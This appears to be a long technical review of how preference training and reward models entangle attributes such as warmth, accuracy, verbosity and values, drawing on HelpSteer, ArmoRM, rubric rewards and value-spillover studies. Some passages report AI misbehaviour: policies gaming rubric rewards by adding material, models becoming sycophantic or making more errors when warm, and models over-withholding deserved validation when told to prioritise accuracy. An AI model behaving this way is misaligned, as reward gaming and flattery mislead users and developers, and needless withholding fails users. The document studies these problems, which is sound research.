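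OpenAI therefore instructed Codex, its coding agent, not to mention such creatures. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the instruction appeared twice in the prompt and made an exception for creatures that were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". Such an instruction suppresses the habit without changing the reward or the data behind it. Filtering changes the data, but it only catches words that someone has noticed, and a reward for playfulness could favor a different verbal tic next time.

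Zhao, Wu and colleagues tested a way to stop a habit from spreading to other prompts. During fine-tuning, they added a KL penalty that kept the model's answers without a system prompt close to those it gave before training. When they repeated the helpful-assistant experiment with this penalty, the rate at which Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins under other prompts fell from 39% to 4.5%, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly, to 61%. The penalty therefore limits where a habit appears but doesn't remove it, and it would offer little protection if developers later used the affected answers to train the model under its default prompt.

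### When both attributes are wanted

The goblin references were a harmless, unintended stylistic habit. They were easy to count, and OpenAI could remove them without losing anything it valued except an occasional apt metaphor. Errors that accompany warmth are harder to find because someone has to check the facts, and standard tests of knowledge and mathematics mostly did not detect them. Developers also can't simply remove warmth, because many users want it and some need it.

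Warmth and accuracy do not have to conflict, since a person can correct a mistake kindly. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as skilled therapists' responses. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) report promising safety results from a similar approach. Pairing difficult users with warm, calming replies in training preserved warmth and reduced compliance with harmful requests.

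Telling a model to put accuracy first can make it too reluctant to validate users. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 390 conversations that might invite sycophancy and 110 in which the user deserved validation. An instruction to prioritize accuracy reduced sycophancy in every model, but every model also withheld deserved validation more often. About half of these new failures were severe. In a smaller test with four assistants, a prompt that explicitly allowed warmth still increased such failures in two of them.

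## Rating each attribute separately

A preference label does not record why an answer won. Developers can instead ask annotators to rate each attribute separately, train a reward model to predict each rating, and decide how much weight to give each one. Separate cost models already do this for harm, and two-head reward models do something similar for length. The approach works only if the ratings measure different things and the reward model learns to distinguish them.

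### The HelpSteer datasets

The chipmaker NVIDIA built its HelpSteer dataset partly to stop reward models from favoring long answers. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HELPSTEER*, had a 43-billion-parameter model write four answers to each of about 10,000 prompts. Roughly 200 annotators in the United States then rated the answers from 0 to 4 on five attributes:

- **Helpfulness:** how useful the answer is overall.
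- **Correctness:** whether it is accurate and covers everything the prompt requires.
- **Coherence:** whether it is clear and consistent.
- **Complexity:** how sophisticated its language is.
- **Verbosity:** how wordy or detailed it is.

One annotator rated each answer on all five attributes, without comparing it to other answers. The finished dataset contains 37,120 rated answers.

The next version, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), used about 1,000 annotators, with at least three rating each answer. Annotators rated two answers to the same prompt one after the other, which helped them use the scale consistently. For each answer, the researchers kept the three ratings that agreed most. They discarded about half of all annotations, leaving 21,362 answers to 10,681 prompts.

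The table shows how strongly each attribute correlated with helpfulness. The last column measures agreement between annotators, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. Agreement on helpfulness was 0.79.

| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | Annotator agreement, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
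| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.55 |

The researchers conclude from the fall in the verbosity correlation that wordiness influenced annotators less. But the average answer had also grown from 497 characters to 1,493. Extra words are more likely to add something useful when answers are very short, so the correlation could have fallen even if annotators judged as before.

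The researchers suggest that factual correctness mattered more to overall helpfulness because stronger models had made nearly all answers coherent. Discarding inconsistent ratings probably also strengthened the correlation, because random errors weaken it.

### What a correlation of 0.94 leaves

The square of the correlation between two ratings is the share of variance they have in common. For helpfulness and correctness, this share rose from 73% in HelpSteer to 89% in HelpSteer2. A reward model trained on HelpSteer2 has to learn the difference between the two attributes from the remaining 11%, some of which is rating error.

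The two ratings would favor different answers in about 11% of pairs, down from 18%, according to the earlier formula for normally distributed attributes. That is roughly 1,150 pairs in HelpSteer2. The true number could be quite different because the ratings have only a few levels and many pairs are tied.

In HelpSteer, coherence, complexity and verbosity add little information about helpfulness beyond correctness. Correctness alone explains 72.7% of the variance in helpfulness, and all four attributes together explain 73.0%.

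Correctness and helpfulness ratings overlap partly because of how the two attributes are defined. Under HelpSteer2's guidelines, an answer earns the top correctness score only if it contains no errors and fully completes the task, and the top helpfulness score only if it fully matches the spirit of the request. An accurate answer that ignores half the request therefore loses points on both. Rating factual accuracy and completeness separately would make the correctness score easier to interpret.

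Overlapping ratings can still train a good reward model. On RewardBench, a model trained on HelpSteer2 chose the better answer 88.8% of the time, compared with 66.1% for the same base model trained on HelpSteer. But RewardBench tests only the overall choice, so it does not measure whether the model distinguishes correctness from helpfulness.

The policies trained with HelpSteer2 suggest that a separate correctness score gives limited control. Wang, Dong and colleagues combined the scores into one reward:

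0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence.

Correctness had the largest weight, yet PPO training on this reward lowered the policy's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 60.3% to 56.3%. The researchers suspect that the training prompts contained too few multiple-choice questions. DPO on pairs selected by helpfulness alone raised the score to 63.2%. The researchers attribute this increase to the strong correlation between helpfulness and correctness.

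Wang, Dong and colleagues got a similar result with the first dataset. They trained a model to write answers that matched requested attribute scores, then repeated the training with one attribute left out. Leaving out correctness lowered the TruthfulQA score from 56.1% to 54.7%, but leaving out verbosity lowered it further, to 52.2%. Each rating seems to add something useful, but the verbosity rating mattered more than the correctness rating for this measure of correctness.

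Numerical ratings have an advantage over comparisons, which only determine score differences between answers to the same prompt. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) trained small reward models on HelpSteer2 and used them to select the best 30% of answers across many prompts. Models trained on ratings selected answers that annotators had rated 0.18 points higher, on average, than those selected by Bradley-Terry models trained on comparisons. This shows that ratings make answers to different prompts easier to compare, but it doesn't show that ratings separate attributes.

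### The halo effect

Ratings of different attributes can correlate because the attributes occur together, or because the rater's overall impression influences every rating. The second cause is the halo effect, which the psychologist Edward Thorndike documented in 1920. For example, a teacher who likes an essay's argument may overlook its grammatical mistakes. But students who argue well also tend to have good grammar, so marks for argument and grammar would correlate even if the teacher judged both perfectly.

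The remedy depends on why the attributes are correlated. If they really occur together, developers need unusual examples that separate them, such as correct but incoherent answers. If the cause is a halo effect, those examples won't help much, because annotators will still rate both attributes similarly. In Hosking and colleagues' study, for example, crowdworkers reported extra factual errors in irrelevant answers.

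HelpSteer2's ratings show a hint of a halo effect. Helpfulness and correctness ratings correlate at 0.94, although two annotators rating the same attribute agree at only 0.79. If annotators' errors on the two attributes were independent, the correlation between three-annotator averages could be at most about 0.92. The actual correlation is higher, so the errors seem to be related.

This doesn't prove a halo effect, because an annotator who mistakes a true statement for a false one has good reason to lower both ratings. A correlation between ratings doesn't show whether the cause was a general impression or a specific mistake that affects two attributes.

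### An audit of AI essay raters

Language models now produce many of the ratings used to train and evaluate other models, and they may have their own halo effects. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested this in a pre-registered audit in which twelve language models scored 977 Portuguese essays on five competencies. The essays were written for practice in the format of Brazil's national secondary-school exam.

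Each model's scores for different competencies correlated at 0.48 to 0.79. To remove the part of this correlation due to real differences between essays, Sunkavalli fitted a statistical model that predicts each score from the essay's overall quality, the rater's severity and the difficulty of the competency. The halo measure is the average correlation between the prediction errors for different competencies. For example, the errors correlate if a rater who scores an essay higher than predicted on grammar also tends to score it higher than predicted on argument.

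The AI raters averaged 0.26 on this measure, compared with 0.15 for trained human raters. The difference barely passed the 0.10 threshold that Sunkavalli had set in advance. But the human raters had scored different essays, in English and on different traits.

In a follow-up that was not pre-registered, AI raters scored two of the English essay sets on the same traits as the human raters. Sunkavalli then fitted one statistical model to both groups' scores, a step called calibration, and the result reversed.

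| Raters and calibration | Halo, first essay set | Halo, second essay set |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters, calibrated alone | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Human raters, calibrated with AI raters | 0.36 and 0.47 | 0.53 and 0.59 |
| AI raters, calibrated with human raters | 0.19 (median) | 0.37 (median) |

The first two rows describe the same kind of human ratings, so the calibration greatly affects the result. This is probably because the statistical model estimates each essay's quality from the raters it includes. If they are all people, the model treats an impression they share as real quality, but if AI raters outnumber them, it can treat the same impression as an error that affects every trait. The combined calibration may therefore exaggerate the human halo.

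Sunkavalli therefore considers it unresolved whether AI raters have a larger halo effect than people do, and warns that measurements of the effect are not comparable between studies with different calibrations or scoring tasks.

When six of the cheaper AI raters in the audit scored each competency in a separate request, their median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six improved. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate judgments by default to reduce the same effect. Developers could try something similar with people by having different annotators rate different attributes.

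### Whether AI judges distinguish attributes

Early studies found that AI judges distinguished attributes poorly. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024) reports that language models' ratings of different attributes correlated with each other significantly more than people's ratings did, even for GPT-4.

*Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) analyzed 12,000 judgments by GPT-4o to find common factors behind its ratings. The ratings for correctness, completeness and style all had loadings of about 0.8 on the same factor, meaning that they closely followed it. Correctness also had a loading of 0.57 on a second factor, so GPT-4o partly distinguished it from style.

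Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, examined several popular judges on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of difficult user requests. Most criteria had factor correlations above 0.93. Without an independent measure of the answers' quality, we cannot tell how far a halo effect explains correlations like these.

Newer, more encouraging evidence comes from *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), which compared how experts, crowdworkers and two AI judges rated summaries for coherence, relevance, consistency and fluency. The AI judges separated the four criteria about as sharply as the experts did, while the crowdworkers gave each summary nearly the same rating on all four. This matters because crowdworkers supply many of the labels in preference data.

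But the AI judges grouped the criteria differently from the experts. The experts' coherence ratings tended to agree with their relevance ratings, and their consistency ratings with their fluency ratings. A judge can therefore give four distinct ratings without measuring the same four attributes as an expert.

### How ArmoRM combines nineteen scores

Even with good separate ratings, a developer usually needs a single reward to train a policy. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduces ArmoRM, a reward model that combines scores for 19 attributes, including the five from HelpSteer and others such as honesty, safety and code readability.

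The researchers took an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model and kept its internal features fixed. They then used linear regression on ratings from eight datasets to predict each attribute from those features. Because the features are fixed and each attribute has its own weights, the other 18 attributes don't affect the weights for any given one. If helpfulness ratings rise with verbosity, the predicted helpfulness score will too.

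Wang, Dong and colleagues argue that training a reward model to predict HelpSteer2's verbosity ratings lets it distinguish verbosity from quality. Predicting verbosity could help, because their training also changes the model's internal features. But the loss does not penalize the model for using length in its helpfulness score too.

Wang, Xiong and colleagues found that most of ArmoRM's scores were highly correlated with verbosity. They therefore subtract a multiple of the verbosity score v from each attribute score r:

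corrected score = r − λv.

Each attribute has its own λ, chosen so that the corrected score has no rank correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback, the reference dataset.

A small network called a gate then reads the prompt and assigns each corrected score a weight. The weights are never negative, and they add up to 1. The gate can give safety more weight when a prompt is likely to elicit a dangerous answer and less when a prompt asks for help with mathematics. The researchers trained the gate on ten preference datasets with the Bradley-Terry loss, leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

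ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the reward model it was built from and 89.3 for a HelpSteer2 model with more than 40 times as many parameters. The comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the verbosity correction, because the attribute ratings and the gate changed at the same time.

### Why zero on one dataset is not zero on another

The verbosity correction depends on how strongly a score rises with verbosity in the reference data. For an ordinary correlation, the value that brings it to zero is

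λ = correlation × (spread of the score ÷ spread of verbosity),

where spread is the standard deviation. If any of these quantities changes on another dataset, the same λ may remove too little or too much.

For example, helpfulness and verbosity ratings in HelpSteer have a correlation of 0.26 and similar spreads, which gives λ ≈ 0.27. Subtracting 0.27 times verbosity from helpfulness would remove the preference for wordy answers in HelpSteer, but in HelpSteer2 it would change the correlation from 0.06 to about −0.10, creating a preference for concise answers.

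The correlation can also be zero across a dataset but nonzero on particular prompts, as Fein and colleagues found with a different length correction. ArmoRM's gate can make this worse. Suppose a corrected score rises with verbosity on coding questions and falls by the same amount on casual ones. Its overall correlation may be zero, but if the gate uses the score mainly for coding questions, it brings back the preference for wordy answers. The gate also learns from preference labels, which may favor length.

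Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, examined how ArmoRM internally represents helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity, and compared it with a Skywork reward model that produces only one score. Each attribute corresponds to a direction in the model's activations. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. The cosines ranged from 0.34 to 0.95 in ArmoRM and from 0.53 to 0.92 in the Skywork model, so even ArmoRM represents some attributes in nearly the same way.

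ArmoRM did use more varied parts of the network than the Skywork model. Nadaf listed the ten components that contributed most to the reward for each attribute and measured how much the lists overlapped, where 1 means identical lists. The overlap was 0.43 to 0.67 in ArmoRM and 0.82 to 1.00 in the Skywork model. However, the size of a component's contribution did not predict how much the reward changed when Nadaf altered that component, so this is weak evidence that ArmoRM judges the attributes separately.

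Two methods from 2025 treat correlated attributes differently:

- *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) trains an overall preference score and several attribute scores on the same internal features. Its theory assumes that the attribute scores, taken together, correlate positively with the preference, so the method uses the correlation instead of removing it.
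- *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) does not start with named attributes. It uses principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions of variation in the data, to split preferences into many scores. But if correctness and confidence nearly always rise together, one direction may combine them. Someone also has to work out what each direction means.

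### Rubrics written for each prompt

Rubric-based rewards replace a fixed list of attributes with criteria written for each prompt. A rubric for a medical question might require the answer to name the likely cause, recommend urgent care and avoid a particular drug. A language model judges whether the answer meets each criterion. *RAR^2* (2026) gives the standard way of combining the results:

reward = sum of (weight × criterion score) ÷ sum of the positive weights.

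Because the criteria depend on the prompt, a rubric can reward detail in a travel plan but not in a yes-or-no answer. Rubrics therefore work well for partly informative attributes. But a weighted sum can easily count the same attribute several times.

*Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives an example in which one answer explains the benefits and drawbacks of longer hours, but a less informative answer scores higher because its recommendation satisfies three overlapping criteria. Minor criteria can also outweigh an essential one. If correctness and three points of style have equal weight, a polished wrong answer scores 0.75 and a plain correct one scores 0.25.

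Criteria in automatically written rubrics often seem to overlap. *CDRRM* (2026) reports that most examples in existing rubric datasets had at least seven criteria. The researchers deleted one to three criteria at random, retrained the reward model, and concluded that many of the criteria were redundant.

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) proposes testing for redundancy by removing a criterion and asking whether anything except the distribution of points has changed. Criteria can be related without being redundant. For example, code has to compile before it can pass its tests, but the two criteria measure different things.

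*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reduces the influence of repeated criteria by randomly leaving some out during training. If a rubric contains three versions of the same requirement and each is dropped independently half the time, all three are absent together only 12.5% of the time. The method therefore groups similar criteria and drops each group as a whole, so the requirement is absent half the time. This prevents a policy from always relying on the requirement, but all three versions still count whenever the group is kept.

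Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, replace the weighted sum with a method from educational testing. They treat each criterion like an exam question, with its own difficulty and a measure of how well it distinguishes good answers from poor ones. The reward is the level of quality that best explains all the results. With one small policy, this raised the average share of criteria met by 1.7 points over the weighted sum.

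Their method assumes that the criteria are independent once the answer's overall quality is known. Overlapping criteria break this assumption, because an answer that meets one will usually meet the others, whatever its overall quality. The method also reduces the criteria to a single measure of quality, so it is better suited to combining evidence about one attribute than to balancing several, such as accuracy and warmth.

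Criteria can also depend on each other by design. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, points out that a simple weighted sum ignores prerequisites. An answer that misdiagnoses an illness might still earn points for recommending a standard treatment for the illness it names. A developer can prevent this by awarding those points only if the diagnosis is correct.

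Even without redundant criteria, a rubric can favor some attributes because they are easier to write down. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classified 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts and found that 90.2% of the total weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% for avoiding something. During training, the share of "containing" criteria that the policy satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoiding" criteria it satisfied fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

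A policy can raise a rubric-based reward by adding material, even if no criterion mentions length. Rubric writers can list the facts a good answer needs, but not every way an answer might become bloated, overconfident or misleading.

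## Training on one value and measuring the others

Length, confidence and warmth show in the wording of an answer, while values such as honesty and respect for a user's autonomy show mainly in what an assistant does when two considerations conflict. Developers describe such values in documents like Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, and then train models on examples of them. Values can be correlated with one another in preference data, just as surface attributes are. The warmth study measured the side effects of training on a single trait, and researchers have since run a similar experiment on dozens of values at once.

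### Forty-nine values, one at a time

*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) begins with 66 values from Anthropic's constitution. They include avoiding padding, giving honest feedback when a user hopes for praise, and validating emotions without amplifying them. Some are in tension, such as acknowledging uncertainty and answering well-established questions without unnecessary hedging.

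The researchers used base versions of Olmo 3 and Qwen 3, in two sizes each, which had been trained only to predict text. They first trained each model to follow instructions, using 19,748 examples that a language model had classified as irrelevant to all 66 values.

The preference pairs came from six public datasets, including HH, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. For each value, the language model Qwen3.6 27B judged which answer in a pair followed it better. A pair qualified if the judge's probabilities for the two answers differed by at least 0.5. Forty-nine values had enough qualifying pairs for each to have its own dataset of 4,000, with no pair in more than one dataset. The researchers then used DPO to train a separate copy of each base model on each value, producing 196 policies.

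The 0.5 threshold matters because ordinary preference pairs differ much less in the values they express. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked models' stances on topics such as immigration during training. Instruction tuning on real chats raised one model's share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it in the first tenth of training. DPO on UltraFeedback moved the shares of supportive, neutral and opposed answers by at most 13 points on the three reported topics. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small shifts under DPO to chosen and rejected answers that took nearly the same stances. The side effects Liu and colleagues measured are therefore probably larger than those of an ordinary mixture of pairs.

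To test the policies, Liu and colleagues generated 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions, or about 340 scenarios for each value. A language model scored how closely each policy's behavior followed the value being tested. Let a be the original model's average score on that value, from 0 to 1, and a′ the score after training on some other value. The effect is

(a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the score rises, and (a′ − a) / a if it falls.

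A rise is measured as a fraction of the largest possible rise, and a fall as a fraction of the largest possible fall. If the starting score a is 0.6, a rise to 0.7 gives an effect of 0.25 and a fall to 0.3 gives −0.5. The results form a matrix with a row for each of the 49 trained values and a column for each of the 66 tested values.

Every scenario sets two values against each other, so a reply that favors one usually counts against the other. A negative entry therefore means that a value lost priority. Some negative entries are unavoidable, even if training improves the model overall.

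### How large the side effects were

For Qwen3 8B trained with DPO, the average effect on the trained value was 0.33. The average absolute effect on other values was 0.18, more than half as large. In the most extreme case, training on one value removed 79% of the model's adherence to another. The largest drop in raw score was 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Measurement noise inflates the 0.18 somewhat, because errors in opposite directions don't cancel out once the signs are dropped. But noise can't explain most of it, since almost the same pattern of gains and losses appeared in all four models.

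In a smaller study, *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models on 15 values, also with DPO on public preference data. When annotators had rejected the answer that expressed the value, the researchers swapped the labels so that training always rewarded the value. They then had a language model list the values in each trained model's writing about political issues. Training for creativity also brought out innovation, empathy brought out understanding, and justice brought out fairness. The words in each pair are near-synonyms, so the model listing the values may have given two names to the same passage.

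Training for empathy, honesty or legality made the models refuse harmful instructions more often, and training for violence or deception made them refuse less often. Training for creativity reduced refusals even more. One plausible reason is that a refusal is rarely the more creative of two answers, so training a model to prefer the more creative answer may also teach it not to refuse.

Training on each of the 15 values also made the models more empathetic and validating toward users. Because the effect appeared with all of them, including violence, it is unlikely to come from any one value. It may come from the datasets in general, and a control trained on randomly chosen pairs would help to settle this. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics barely changed, as in the warmth study.

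These figures also overstate what training did on its own, because the models had a system prompt telling them to express the value. Without that prompt, training barely changed how often instruction-tuned models expressed the trained value. In Mistral's model, the rate rose from 2.8% to 4.5% with training alone, to 42.9% with the prompt alone, and to 48.8% with both.

### Predicting the effects before training

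Training hundreds of models to find side effects is expensive, so Liu and colleagues tested whether they could predict the matrix in advance. Their simplest method converts each value's written description into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measures how similar two descriptions are. If similar descriptions meant similar behavior, training on one value should also raise values with similar descriptions. The rank correlation between this similarity and the measured effects was only 0.05.

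The best method used persona vectors. For each value, the base model writes some answers that follow the value and some that oppose it. The persona vector is the average difference between the model's internal activations on the two kinds of answer. The similarity between two values' persona vectors had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the measured effects. That is far better than the descriptions did, but it accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in rank.

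No method of this kind could reach a correlation of 1, because the similarity between A and B is the same in both directions, while training on A may affect B more than training on B affects A. The researchers found a limit of about 0.89 by averaging the effects in the two directions and correlating the averages with the original matrix. If rank correlations behave roughly like ordinary ones, the effects in the two directions correlate at about 0.58, so knowing how honesty training affects tact gives a developer only a rough idea of how tact training affects honesty.

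The persona vectors also helped predict how firmly a model would hold several values at once. The researchers trained Qwen3 8B on 64 different sets of six values. They inserted an answer that violated one of those values into a conversation, had the user ask for more, and checked whether the model went back to behaving as trained. Models did so more reliably when the persona vectors for the values in their set were more similar, with a rank correlation of 0.43. Similarity between the values' written descriptions was not a significant predictor.

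### Preference pairs or the base model

Spillover between values could come from the training pairs. Liu and colleagues used each pair for only one value, but the same pair could qualify for several. An answer that gives honest criticism may also have less padding than the rejected one, and DPO rewards both. Alternatively, the base model may already group certain values together, so that training on a pair that differs in only one value would still shift the others in the group.

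The researchers also trained the models by imitation. For this supervised fine-tuning, Qwen3.6 27B wrote 5,000 answers to new prompts for each value, so none of the preference pairs were used. Comparing the resulting matrices partly separates the influence of the base model from that of the training.

| Difference between the two matrices | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Base model only, both trained with DPO | 0.89 to 0.93 |
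| Base model only, both trained by imitation | 0.87 to 0.94 |
| Training data and method only | 0.60 to 0.69 |
| Base model, training data and method | 0.58 to 0.68 |

Changing the data and training method made a large difference, but the comparison can't separate their effects because both changed together. Changing the base model made little difference. When the training differed, the average correlation was about 0.65 whether or not the base model was the same, so the peculiarities of a single base model explain little of the spillover.

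The base models could still all share some groupings of values. Their persona vectors suggest that they do, since the similarities between values in one model had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with those in another. Shared groupings could explain why the two kinds of training agree as much as they do. But Qwen3.6 27B labeled the preference pairs, wrote the answers for imitation and judged the tests, so how it interprets the values could also produce some of the agreement.

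A pilot study provides evidence that doesn't depend on preference pairs. Liu's research note *Mapping the Space of LLM Values* used either DPO or a system prompt to make a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model follow one of nine rules, such as not telling white lies. The two methods had significantly correlated effects on how well the model followed the other eight rules. A system prompt involves no training, so the model must have already associated the rules with each other. However, the model had been through instruction tuning, so the association may not have come from pretraining.

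Sun, Conmy and Engels (2026), in *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, predicted changes in a model's ranking of values by measuring how well the average training example matched each value. In a shorter paper on Olmo 3 7B, *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, the predictions for DPO had a rank correlation of 0.741 with the actual changes. Using 1% of a dataset gave similar predictions, so the data's influence is spread widely across the examples.

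But when Sun and colleagues trained a model on faulty computer code, some of its safety-related values also fell. A prediction based on the text alone missed this because the prompts were ordinary programming requests, while one based on the model's activations was moderately successful. The link between bad code and unsafe values therefore seems to depend on how the model represents the code.

Sun and colleagues also found that many values rise and fall together according to how closely they are tied to refusing requests. This pattern partly remained after they rewrote the test to avoid refusals. A list of 66 values may therefore contain far fewer that training can change separately.

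The most direct test would be to train on counterfactual pairs that differ in only one value. Any remaining spillover would have to come from the model. Liu and colleagues calculated the persona vectors from the actual DPO pairs, which should have captured whatever else the model learned from them. The predictions improved by only a small, statistically insignificant amount, perhaps because ordinary pairs give a weaker contrast than answers written to oppose each other.

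### What reward models inherit

Some of a reward model's biases may predate its preference training. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this for one pair of values in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They had ten leading reward models, each built from Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

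In earlier work, a Gemma reward model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while a Llama reward model from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, favored "Freedom". To measure the difference more broadly, Christian and colleagues used 54 versions of the question and a validated word list from psychology. The list separates agency words, such as "success", which concern individual goals, from communion words, such as "friends", which concern relationships. Llama reward models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma reward models did. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing ever, so the models were not just favoring familiar words.

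The same difference appeared in the probabilities that the original language models gave to these words, both before and after instruction tuning. Christian and colleagues also treated the difference between two language models as a reward, much as Blank and colleagues did with the writers of chosen and rejected answers. For a word with probability p in Gemma and q in Llama, they calculated

½(p + q) × (ln q − ln p).

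Because of the first factor, words that neither model would use don't dominate the result. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 combinations of Llama and Gemma models compared, and the gap generally grew with model size.

They then trained their own Llama and Gemma reward models on identical preference data. With about 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. It took about 100,000 pairs to largely remove it, and even that wasn't enough when they compared either model with one built from Qwen. Two reward models from other researchers still differed after more than 630,000 pairs, but their training method was designed to preserve more of the original language model.

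This may be compatible with the finding that side effects are nearly the same in different base models, because two models can start with different priorities and shift in the same direction. Christian and colleagues compare what models favor, while Liu and colleagues subtract the original model's score and compare only the changes. The studies also used different values and mostly different model families.

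One-word answers are a narrow test, and a preference for "Freedom" over "Love" can't be scored as right or wrong. But the result does show that preference data don't fully determine a reward model's values. A model trained on only 4,000 pairs for each value, as in Liu and colleagues' experiment, would probably keep many of its initial preferences.

### A value and a style chosen together

When a value and a surface attribute predict people's choices equally well, which one a model relies on depends on its existing bias. Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) measured this bias in *Deep Value Benchmark*. They showed models a series of choices by one user. For example, the user might always prefer an AI agent that avoids harm and uses formal language to one that promotes justice and uses informal language. The test then swapped the language styles, and the model had to predict whether the same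 user would choose an informal agent that avoids harm or a formal one that promotes justice.

The benchmark combines 11 values with 20 stylistic preferences that raters judged shallow, in settings such as healthcare and finance. It tests learning from examples in a prompt, with no change to the model's weights, so it doesn't directly measure what models learn from preference training.

Across nine models from 2024 and early 2025, predictions followed the underlying value in only 30% of cases. The table also gives results for the same models when asked to reason step by step or told explicitly to follow that value.

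| Model | Standard prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | Told to follow the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40% | 37% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 34% | 30% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24% | 19% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 23% | 21% | 27% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 35% | 21% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 20% | 29% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 23% | 28% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 23% | 25% |
| Llama 3 8B | 37% | 30% | 36% |

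Larger models did slightly worse overall than smaller ones from the same family. Step-by-step reasoning also lowered scores, apparently because the models' explanations often focused on style. The value mattered more than the setting. Models followed tradition 51% of the time and universalism 42%, both well above the average.

### When the examples support both readings

The models arguably made no mistake. A user who always chooses the harmless, formal agent may care about harm, formality or both, and the examples don't favor any of these explanations. The models should therefore find each explanation as likely as they did before seeing any examples. The results fit this well, since models followed the value 31% of the time after five examples and 30% after 20 or 40. If so, the 30% reflects how plausible the models found each explanation to begin with, rather than how often they failed.

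It is harder to judge whether that starting point is reasonable. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that predicting the choice that fits the value isn't always right, and recommend comparing models with each other instead of expecting a score of 100%. They checked the benchmark with human participants, who predicted the value-based choice in 91% of cases. But those participants already knew which value the user preferred, so the figure doesn't show how well people would do on the ambiguous task.

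The explicit instruction answers the objection better. When the researchers told the models to follow the value, only one reading was correct, yet the average rose only to 33%. The models did well when the researchers also named the value behind each option, so they could apply a value but had trouble working out from a series of choices which value the user held.

When examples are ambiguous, models sometimes learn the more abstract feature. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) gave GPT-3 models examples in which two features predicted the label equally well. The models strongly preferred sentiment to punctuation, the more superficial feature. Instructions could shift such preferences, but strong ones were hard to overcome. What a model learns from ambiguous examples therefore depends on which attributes could explain them, and a style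 such as formality may be easier to recognize than a value such as fidelity.

Real preference data usually contain some exceptions, in which the value and the style favor different answers. The benchmark excludes these by design, so developers can't use it to estimate how many a model would need.

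## Why correct labels can still teach the wrong attribute

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) proves that, even with unlimited data, DPO usually gives some weight to a spurious attribute that often accompanies the valued one. There is an important exception, which depends on how the labels arose. The theorem also leads to a simple remedy, training on pairs of equally good answers.

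### How a spurious attribute gains weight

Moya and colleagues describe each answer by a fixed list of attributes, some causal and some spurious, and make four assumptions:

- The policy scores an answer by a weighted sum of its attributes.
- Changing only the spurious attributes would not change anyone's preference.
- No attribute is an exact combination of the others.
- Score differences are small, so a straight line can replace the middle of the logistic curve.

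Suppose there is one causal attribute and one spurious attribute. For each pair, let x be the chosen answer's causal attribute minus the rejected answer's, and let z be the same difference for the spurious attribute. Training adds a weight v to the causal attribute and w to the spurious one, and it settles when

v × average of x² + w × average of xz = (2/β) × average of x

v × average of xz + w × average of z² = (2/β) × average of z.

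If the averages of x² and z² are both 1, and r is the average of xz, the spurious weight is

w = (2/β) × (average of z − r × average of x) ÷ (1 − r²).

The first term in the numerator is how much more of the spurious attribute the chosen answers have than the rejected ones. The second is the part of that difference that the causal attribute explains.

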